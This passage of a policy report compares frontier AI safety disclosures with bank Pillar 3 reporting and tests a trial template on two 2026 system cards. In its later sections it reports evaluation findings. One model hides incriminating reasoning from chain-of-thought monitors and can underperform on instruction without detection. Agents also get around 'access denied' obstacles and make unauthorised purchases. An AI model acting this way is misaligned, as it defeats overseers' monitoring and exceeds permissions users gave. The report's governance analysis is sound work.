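The Commission could not enforce any of these duties in the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them. Developers have until 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two months of enforcement is too little to show how strictly the Commission will check compliance.

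### American laws and voluntary schemes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety policy and follow it. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of any outside evaluators. They also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which cover some of what system cards leave out.

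The California legislature declared in the act that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required", a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI safety rules. Reporting is now mandatory but hardly standardised, because the law lists topics without prescribing a layout. A developer can comply by putting the information in its system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The Pillar 3 rule on confidential items is much the same.

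New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long experience of reading risk disclosures. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's law does not require audits, so outsiders depend mainly on the developer's own account unless the attorney general investigates.

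The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participants answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes their answers. Because the questions are the same for everyone, readers can easily find what each company says on a subject, but the answers are prose, as in a bank's Table OVA. Two companies may both say they test their models before release but run very different tests.

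| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives it | Layout | Who checks | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Signatories to the code's transparency chapter | AI Office and national authorities on request; downstream providers | Set items, optional form | AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU Model Report | Signatories with the most advanced models | AI Office; a summary for the public where necessary | Set contents, no form | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | As above |
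| EU training-data summary | All providers of general-purpose models | The public | Prescribed form | AI Office | As above; older models from August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The public; the state for incidents and internal use | Set topics | Attorney general | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public and the state | Set topics | New state office and attorney general | In force from January 2027 |
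| OECD framework | Volunteers | The public | Common questions, free answers | No outside audit | Open to participants |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not fit easily into the table because it is mainly about how companies control themselves. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the auditors examined the figures in system cards, the accord could make those documents more credible without making them easier to compare.

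### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers outside the companies have tried to impose a common structure. Academics at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies and their flagship models.

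The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A developer earns the point for risk evaluation, for instance, if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model.

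The team asked 23 companies for reports that addressed every indicator. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion, then sent the companies their scores. On average, each company clarified or corrected about 19 disclosures, which raised its score by nearly ten points. A developer's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the researchers.

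IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. On average, the companies earned 27% of the available points for what goes into a model, 46% for the model itself and 49% for what happens after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or answers that were in the training data.

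The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two editions measured different things, so the drop does not by itself show that developers became less transparent. The researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Stanford University (2025) also cautioned readers about the new criteria when it announced the scores.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024, a company could get a point for clearly describing several abilities, even in terms as vague as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some changes made points easier to earn. For example, a company could now earn a point for energy use by naming its cloud supplier and stating that the supplier had the figure.

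The 2025 edition also added xAI and Midjourney, without which its average would be 45.5. All 14 companies in the 2024 index, out of 19 developers contacted, had sent reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). They used those reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points after it did not send a report, and Meta's fell by 29 although it sent one. These two account for 66 of the 93 points lost by the six companies whose declines Wan and colleagues list.

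Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in the scoring can explain. But the index cannot show how much of the overall fall came from companies disclosing less, because more than half of its questions were replaced at once. The Basel Committee also revises its templates, but a bank's CET1 ratio is still in row 5 of KM1, so readers can follow it from year to year.

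The score also measures whether information is public, not whether the model is safe, so a company would gain points for publishing alarming test results. The disclosure score that Giner and colleagues gave European banks had the same limitation.

Of the companies that did not take part, one said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, another said this type of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also tried an AI agent, a program that searches and reads documents on its own. For each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information the team had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. The same problem applies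 to UK Finance's claim that AI tools will make common formats unnecessary.

### STREAM

The index checks only whether a developer published its risk tests, whereas STREAM is a reporting standard for checking whether a reader could understand them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological weapons risk.

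It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what score would raise or remove concern, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, how the grading rules arose, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, and methods used to get the model's best performance |
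| Performance | 3 | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and who they were, or another comparison if there is none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the criterion on the number of questions, for example, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also give the full length and explain how it chose the questions. A developer that picked the hardest 50 of 200 questions would get a much lower score from the same model than one that picked 50 at random.

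To meet the criterion on what a score means, the developer has to state in advance which range of scores would support which conclusion. In one of the standard's example answers, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, because a multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work. A reader needs this explanation to see that scores of 55% and 65% lead to different conclusions.

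The model report itself must contain all the required information, even if another paper already does, so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence, much as the Basel rules limit signposting. A developer may withhold details that could help a terrorist, without penalty, if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This is stricter than the Pillar 3 rule, under which a bank explains its own omission and nobody else has to vouch for it.

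STREAM assesses only reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for a reader to notice the flaws.

### What reviewers found missing

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually, two of the three reviewers assessed each test separately before the group agreed on a grade. The reviewers also invited the companies' safety teams to object before the grades were final. Because some criteria are alternatives, the reviewers counted 23 in total. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

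Individual tests scored much lower than this combined result. The best-reported test in OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. Google gave a margin of error but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

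The missing human score affected how readers would see the result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its card showed improvement but not whether the level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

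A change in a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's creators required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them. A reader of the card alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on this test. OpenAI could not have followed the creators' recommended version because they published it only after the card appeared.

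None of the reports gave sample questions, full details of how testers tried to get the model to perform at its best, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without seeing one, a reader cannot tell whether the questions test simple recall or the planning of an attack. Companies may have good reasons to keep such material secret, but they could redact the dangerous parts or publish a single question.

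These findings are limited because they come from only three reports, all older than the standard, and the reviewers had helped write that standard. The reviewers also chose companies that were already ahead on this subject, so the industry as a whole was probably worse at the time. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over the years, and cards from 2026 may be better.

Shared databases cannot make up for what developers leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results into one layout. The system omits any result that nobody has added to its sources, and it does not assess whether a score is safe enough. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues) proposes public registers with standard measures and an identifying code for each AI system, using the financial reporting format XBRL as a precedent.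 Under this proposal, a regulator could require a particular measure and run the test itself, which would make the developer's choice of what to publish much less important.

### Late and disputed disclosures

A developer can also publish a card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. Google said the March version was an experimental release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but its model card is dated 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said after the release that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public.

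AI developers have had some freedom to decide when a model counts as released, rather than experimental, and which models are at the frontier. Google and OpenAI both relied on such definitions, whereas a bank cannot postpone its year-end in this way. SB 53 reduces that freedom by defining frontier models by computing power and tying the report to deployment.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that developers may disclose selectively or engage in "safetywashing", publishing safety information that does little to improve safety. It recommends outside audits, checks by the platforms that distribute models, and independent benchmarks. Without these measures, a more detailed form could make the problem worse, since a company can fill many fields with favourable results.

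In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety policy required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. The group could make a specific accusation because both the policy and the model's system card were public. But SB 53 holds each developer to its own policy, so a company with a vaguer policy would have been harder to accuse.

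## What a common template for frontier AI models could and could not compare

A few proposals already borrow from financial disclosure. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues come closest to a template by proposing public registers of standard measures modelled on XBRL. Kolt and colleagues mention finance, aviation and healthcare as industries with long-standing reporting practices, but they concentrate on who should receive the information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the same problem for the period before a developer starts training a model. None of these proposals uses a fixed grid like KM1, so the simplest way to test whether one would work is to fill one in.

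### A trial template

The template below is this report's own illustration. It has twelve rows and fits on one page. Its entries come from the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which also opens the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The developers published both summaries with the models in September 2026.

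In the table, misalignment means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as a model exceeding the permissions its user gave it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

A row is "comparable" if both companies answer the same question in the same terms. It is "defined differently" if each company uses its own terms, and "absent" if either company's summary lacks an answer, even if the company gives one elsewhere.

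| | Row | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release date | 22 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Comparable |
| 2 | Earlier models used as a baseline | Mainly Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparable |
| 3 | Biology threshold | CB-1 (known weapons) met; CB-2 (novel weapons) not met | No level given | Absent |
| 4 | Cyber threshold | No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | Critical | Defined differently |
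| 5 | AI research threshold | Far from replacing research staff; no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | No level given | Absent |
| 6 | Tests behind the cyber finding | Internal test suite, with results at least equal to two earlier models | No test named | Absent |
| 7 | Misalignment | Risk of catastrophic harm "low" | Roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation | Defined differently |
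| 8 | Safeguards during tests of agents | Off | Not stated | Absent |
| 9 | Safeguards at release | Expanded biological safeguards; wider margin against cyber jailbreaks | Monitoring for misalignment whenever the model uses tools | Defined differently |
| 10 | Resistance to prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | Defined differently |
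| 11 | Subject of outside testing | AI research, among others | Jailbreaks | Comparable |
| 12 | What got worse | Responses in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Harder to monitor through its written reasoning | Defined differently |

Three rows are comparable, five are defined differently and four are absent. These totals are only a rough guide because they depend on which rows were chosen. The three comparable rows cover dates, baselines and the subjects of outside testing. They help a reader interpret the rest of the table, but they don't measure how dangerous either model is.

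Row 4 is the easiest to misread. For OpenAI, Critical means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing it at every stage. Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. Astra may be the more dangerous model at hacking, but the row doesn't establish this, because the companies used different tests and may mean different things by "new" and "novel". Anthropic might use "novel" only for techniques nobody has seen before, while OpenAI might count a known technique applied to a newly discovered flaw as "new". Only testing both models on the same tasks would show which is more dangerous.

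Some of the information missing from OpenAI's summary appears in its full card, which fills row 8, for example. OpenAI did not use its production safeguards when it tested whether Astra respects restrictions. Anthropic follows the same practice, so the row is comparable. The card also names an outside tester, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two, METR and Frontier Design. A reader with enough time can therefore improve the table, but templates are supposed to save readers that search.

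Row 8 matters because safeguards can change a result more than a new model does. OpenAI tested models in simulated office software, with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to ask the user first. It measured how often the models caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. If OpenAI reported Sol's rate without the policy and another developer reported its model's rate with one, Sol could look more than twice as bad as an identical rival.

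The same problem arises in choosing what to report on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A template that treats each model as a single unit would need a column for each form, much as KM1 gives capital ratios with and without the output floor.

### What carries over from banking

Fixed rows would have the most immediate effect. Someone who reads only OpenAI's overview cannot tell whether Astra's biology status is unchanged, was thought unimportant or is reported elsewhere in the card. A fixed row would require an entry, even if it was only "same level as the previous model". Developers could still add their own measures, as banks can in KM1, if they also reported the required ones.

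A developer would also have to explain any gap, as banks must when they withhold an item. Three standard answers would cover most cases: not tested, tested but withheld, and unchanged since a named earlier report. Developers already publish some information of this kind. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on its redactions and on how it covers unreleased models.

#### Change statements

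OpenAI's card has a change log, with six entries in the card's first four weeks. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the tests wrongly. This is better than the unannounced revisions GARP found in bank data, and any developer could easily do the same.

The log records edits to the document, whereas CR8 breaks down changes in the risk figure itself, separating changes in a bank's loans from changes in its methods. AI developers need that separation too. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. The September card for Opus 5.5 gives the risk as "low", one grade worse, and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning. A CR8-style row would show how much of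 the change came from the model, from new evidence about older models and from a new definition.

Definitions do change. The August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already criticised a change to the weapons threshold. By his account, the threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to build such a weapon, and is now whether it could substitute for scarce human experts. He thinks the new threshold is strictly harder for a model to meet and therefore weakens the policy. He also objects that the change was described as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in the policy itself.

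The new wording affects how readers should understand row 3. The test is now whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and Anthropic says in its summary that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limit its ability to do so. Anthropic may be right that expertise is the main obstacle to building a novel weapon. But a reader who compared "CB-2 not met" with the same words in an older card might be comparing results under two different thresholds. When a developer changes a threshold, it should report at least one model's status under both the old and new definitions.

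#### Predictions and outcomes

CR9 compares a bank's predicted default rates with the actual rates. OpenAI has made a prediction it could check in the same way. It simulated its staff using Astra as a coding agent on more than 54,000 tasks and counted how often the model did something misaligned. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at the third level of severity or above.

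Suppose, for illustration, that Sol had received 100 such flags per million tasks in real use. The simulation would predict about 47 for Astra. If the real figure after three months was 80, readers would know the simulation had predicted too few flags and could trust the next one less. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is more useful for judging risk inside the company than among its customers, so the comparison would have to use data from internal use.

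OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra left such information out. Checking the prediction against later flags would not reveal this, because both counts would rely on what the model writes in its chain of thought.

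Outcomes are also a poor check on predictions about catastrophes. A bank that expects one default a year among 2,000 companies has at least a little data. A developer that predicts its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon could be badly wrong for years before anything happened. So an AI version of CR9 would work for frequent, minor failures but would be of little use for checking predictions about the dangers that the thresholds are meant to address.

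#### A common test beside the developer's own

CMS1 shows a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets (RWA) beside a standardised figure. The AI equivalent would be a test that an outside body runs on every developer's model, with the result shown beside the developer's own. OpenAI's card gives both kinds of result for prompt injection. In the company's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that someone with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

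The failure rates, 0.21% and 8.5%, differ by a factor of 40, but most of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% for one. That is still almost three times OpenAI's 0.21%, probably because the attacks were different. If every developer reported Gray Swan's test with the same number of attempts, readers could compare the numbers in row 10.

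Mowshowitz goes further in *GPT 5.5*, proposing that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. This would be expensive, and developers have good reason not to share test questions about weapons. An outside body could instead hold the questions and run them on each model.

METR already does some of this work for several developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse a company's internal incidents, whether the company's agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how far AI is accelerating its research. METR has also asked OpenAI to answer a pilot questionnaire. Applying one method to every company would be close to the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, in which 32 banks assessed the same borrowers.

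The outside-tester row of a template should also record the length of access, the payment, the question the tester tried to answer and whether the developer could change the report, because a tester's name alone doesn't show how independent or thorough the test was. METR (2026), for example, describes its work on Opus 5.5 as preliminary. METR had access to the model for ten business days, used five tasks and worked without pay. One task was a restricted version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

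### No common unit and no common thresholds

Risk-weighted assets (RWA) can combine a bank's different risks because each is a risk of losing money. A dollar lost on a mortgage reduces capital by as much as a dollar lost on a company loan, so regulators can convert these risks into one total and compare it with the capital that would absorb the losses. Nobody has an agreed way of adding a model's ability to help make a weapon to its ability to break into computers. Safeguards also differ from capital, which can cover any type of loss. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological viruses does not stop a cyberattack. An AI template could have a row for each danger, but it would have no total and no equivalent of the CET1 ratio.

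Three obvious candidates for a common unit are training compute, incident counts and test scores. Training compute is easy to count and already triggers some legal duties, but it measures what went into a model, not its abilities or safeguards. Incident counts record real failures, but they depend on how hard a company looks for failures and reveal little about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Test scores come closer to measuring the abilities that matter, but METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on its own scoring choices.

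Scores are hard to compare even within one company. In its Astra card, OpenAI warns readers that they should generally not compare the results with scores from earlier cards, because its policies, grading methods and data change. The card includes new results for some older models, so readers can compare those models with Astra, but they still can't reliably compare Astra with a competitor's model.

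Thresholds present a deeper problem. A bank estimates its probability of default, but regulators set the formula that uses the estimate. An AI developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests and judges whether the model has met the threshold. Two developers could have identical models that can give a chemistry graduate substantial help but cannot replace a leading specialist. If one developer's threshold concerns help to graduates and the other's concerns replacing specialists, the first will report that its model has met the threshold and the second will report that its model has not, and both will be accurate. With Banks A and B, an analyst could put one bank's estimate into the other's figures and recalculate the ratio. The analyst has no equivalent calculation for the two developers and can only read their definitions.

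A regulator could write common thresholds. Cyber would probably be the easiest place to start, because evaluators can safely give every model the same simulated network to attack. Biology would be harder, because nobody can run the decisive experiment and, as the dispute over Anthropic's wording shows, informed people disagree about which obstacle matters most. Until common thresholds exist, the template should print each developer's definition next to its status, which would make row 4 longer but less misleading.

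### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Some safety information could help an attacker. For example, publishing how a model got through a difficult step in making a pathogen might be worse than publishing nothing. A one-page template would contain mainly statuses and scores, which carry much less of this risk than methods do. A low score for jailbreak resistance might still attract attackers to that model, though they can also find its weaknesses by trying it.

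Commercial secrecy is a broader objection, because it applies to ordinary facts. Belfield notes that companies may regard a model's training dates, training compute, data and even expected abilities as commercially sensitive, since competitors could use them to infer costs and release plans. Belfield proposes weighing each item's sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosing it. Publishing training dates, for example, would give schools, job centres and retraining providers time to prepare. To the complaint that disclosure is a burden, Belfield replies that companies already hold all this information and that documenting it would cost a small fraction of a training run. This reply is convincing if there is a single form, but less so if every country requires a different one.

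Splitting disclosure between the public and the authorities largely answers both objections. The developer gives an authority the full answer to each row, with the evidence, and publishes a shorter one. Sixteen companies accepted this principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They promised to be transparent with the public except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

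Belfield's example is computer security. A company could state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell the government its level on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research institute, and what physical, personnel and computer measures it had taken. The government could then offer help if the company needed it.

In this example, a company will nearly always tell the public that its security is good enough, so the public row is useful only if the authority checks it against the confidential answer, as the European Central Bank compares some of banks' published figures with their returns. An authority could also check the confidential answers against one another. Belfield points out that training time, compute, the amount of data and the expected level of ability should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.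 Like the linkages between bank templates, this check would catch inconsistent answers but miss an error repeated consistently across them.

The line between public and confidential information is hard to draw because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, some details of how a company develops a model are also information about its safeguards. For instance, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a commercial asset and a safeguard.

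They also list what the receiving authority needs: good information security, technical competence, the legal power to act, and independence. An authority without good information security could leak everything the split was supposed to protect. Because one agency may not have all the expertise, they suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies might each receive the information in their own field. The more a template relies on confidential answers, the more it resembles Pillar 2 supervision and the less it supports market discipline.

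### Tuning and ageing

Once a template requires developers to report a test result, they have a reason to train their models to do well on that test. For example, OpenAI says longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, whether or not the answers are more useful. It therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. A developer that trained its model to write longer answers and reported the unadjusted score would gain several points without improving the model. A template would have to specify the adjustment as well as the test.

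The usual defence is to test a model on material it did not see in training. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program whose output it had kept out of Astra's training data. It also wrote some tests after training, including one that measures how often a model tries to get around an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 64% of the time at its highest effort setting, and Astra did so 19% of the time. A common template could similarly rely on an outside body to keep new questions secret.

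Secret questions do not fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its alignment results. It also found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in a test, could do so without its monitors noticing. Banks can choose flattering estimates, but their loans do not behave differently when inspected, as a model might. This is a reason to treat a model's good results with more caution than its bad ones.

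Tests also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models nearly always passed them. It believes that differences between leading models' scores on the original HealthBench, which is just over a year old, are close to being mostly noise. A template that specified particular tests in law could be obsolete before the law took effect. It would be better for the law to specify what to measure, such as how well a model resists prompt injection, and let an expert body replace the tests when needed.

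When a developer replaces a test, new results can't be compared with old ones unless someone runs both versions on the same model. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and kept the old results in the card. With both sets, a reader can tell how much of a later change comes from the new test. Bank regulators had less of this problem because the CET1 ratio stays informative even when every bank has a good one.

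The Basel Committee dealt with an immature subject more recently, when it developed a framework for climate disclosures. In November 2023 it consulted on adding these disclosures to Pillar 3, with tables for banks' governance and strategy and templates for figures such as the emissions of the companies they lend to. The final version, *A framework for the voluntary disclosure of climate-related financial risks* (June 2025), lets each jurisdiction decide whether to adopt it. The Committee explained that the framework needed a reasonable degree of flexibility because the accuracy, consistency and quality of climate data were still evolving. US opposition to the Committee's climate work also contributed to making adoption voluntary.

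An AI template would face both obstacles. Measures for AI are less settled than those for climate, where everyone at least counts emissions in tonnes. Many leading developers are American, so an international template without US support would miss much of the industry. A voluntary and partly flexible format is therefore a realistic start.

AI developers can collect data more easily than banks, though, because they can test their own models whenever they like, while a bank depends on thousands of borrowers to report their emissions. Much of what is missing from the trial template, such as a biology status or a note on whether safeguards were on, requires no new science. There is a good case for making those rows mandatory and leaving the scores flexible until the tests improve. European supervisors waited for voluntary practice to make the first Pillar 3 reports consistent, and many banks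 were still falling short three years later.

### Who would act on the figures

In several of the price studies, bank investors showed little reaction to Pillar 3 reports, despite decades of experience with risk figures. AI investors may have less reason to react, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money privately, and a fund that invests billions can ask for any information it wants. A public share sale would partly change this, because it requires a prospectus that describes the main risks of the investment. Under US rules, a company may first submit a draft confidentially but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

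But a prospectus covers risks to shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. If a model contributed to a disaster that cost far more than its developer was worth, most of the loss would fall on other people. Investors would have good reason to read a row on lawsuits or customers' data, but much less reason to pay for protection against the worst cases. Google, Microsoft and Meta already have public shareholders, but those companies have so many other businesses that a change in one model's biology status is unlikely to move the share price.

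Business customers have more practical uses for a template. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access. OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced security work at first. A security firm choosing between Opus 5.5 and Astra needs row 9 to know what it is paying for, and a company that lets an agent read its email needs row 10 to protect itself. But customers, like shareholders, care mainly about harm to themselves, and a marketing agency loses nothing directly if its model could also help a stranger make a weapon.

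Insurers could fill part of that gap if they covered developers for harm to others. They would want incident counts and comparable test results to set a price, and could make a completed template a condition of cover. But they could also easily exclude catastrophic losses or cap the amount they pay. Insurance is therefore more likely to discipline developers over frequent, moderate harms, such as agents that delete files or make unauthorised purchases, than over rare and extreme ones.

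Regulators have the clearest reason to act, and they can do so without waiting for a market price to move. With a common template, an official at the EU's AI Office comparing several long reports could see which developer had left out its biology status and ask for it. New York's new office could do the same from next year. Regulators could receive the completed template in confidence, so their needs alone do not justify publishing it.

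A stronger reason for publication is that outsiders can hold developers to their own statements, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a template had included a fixed row for which safeguards each threshold requires and whether they were on at release, OpenAI would have had to resolve the ambiguous wording in its policy before releasing the model.
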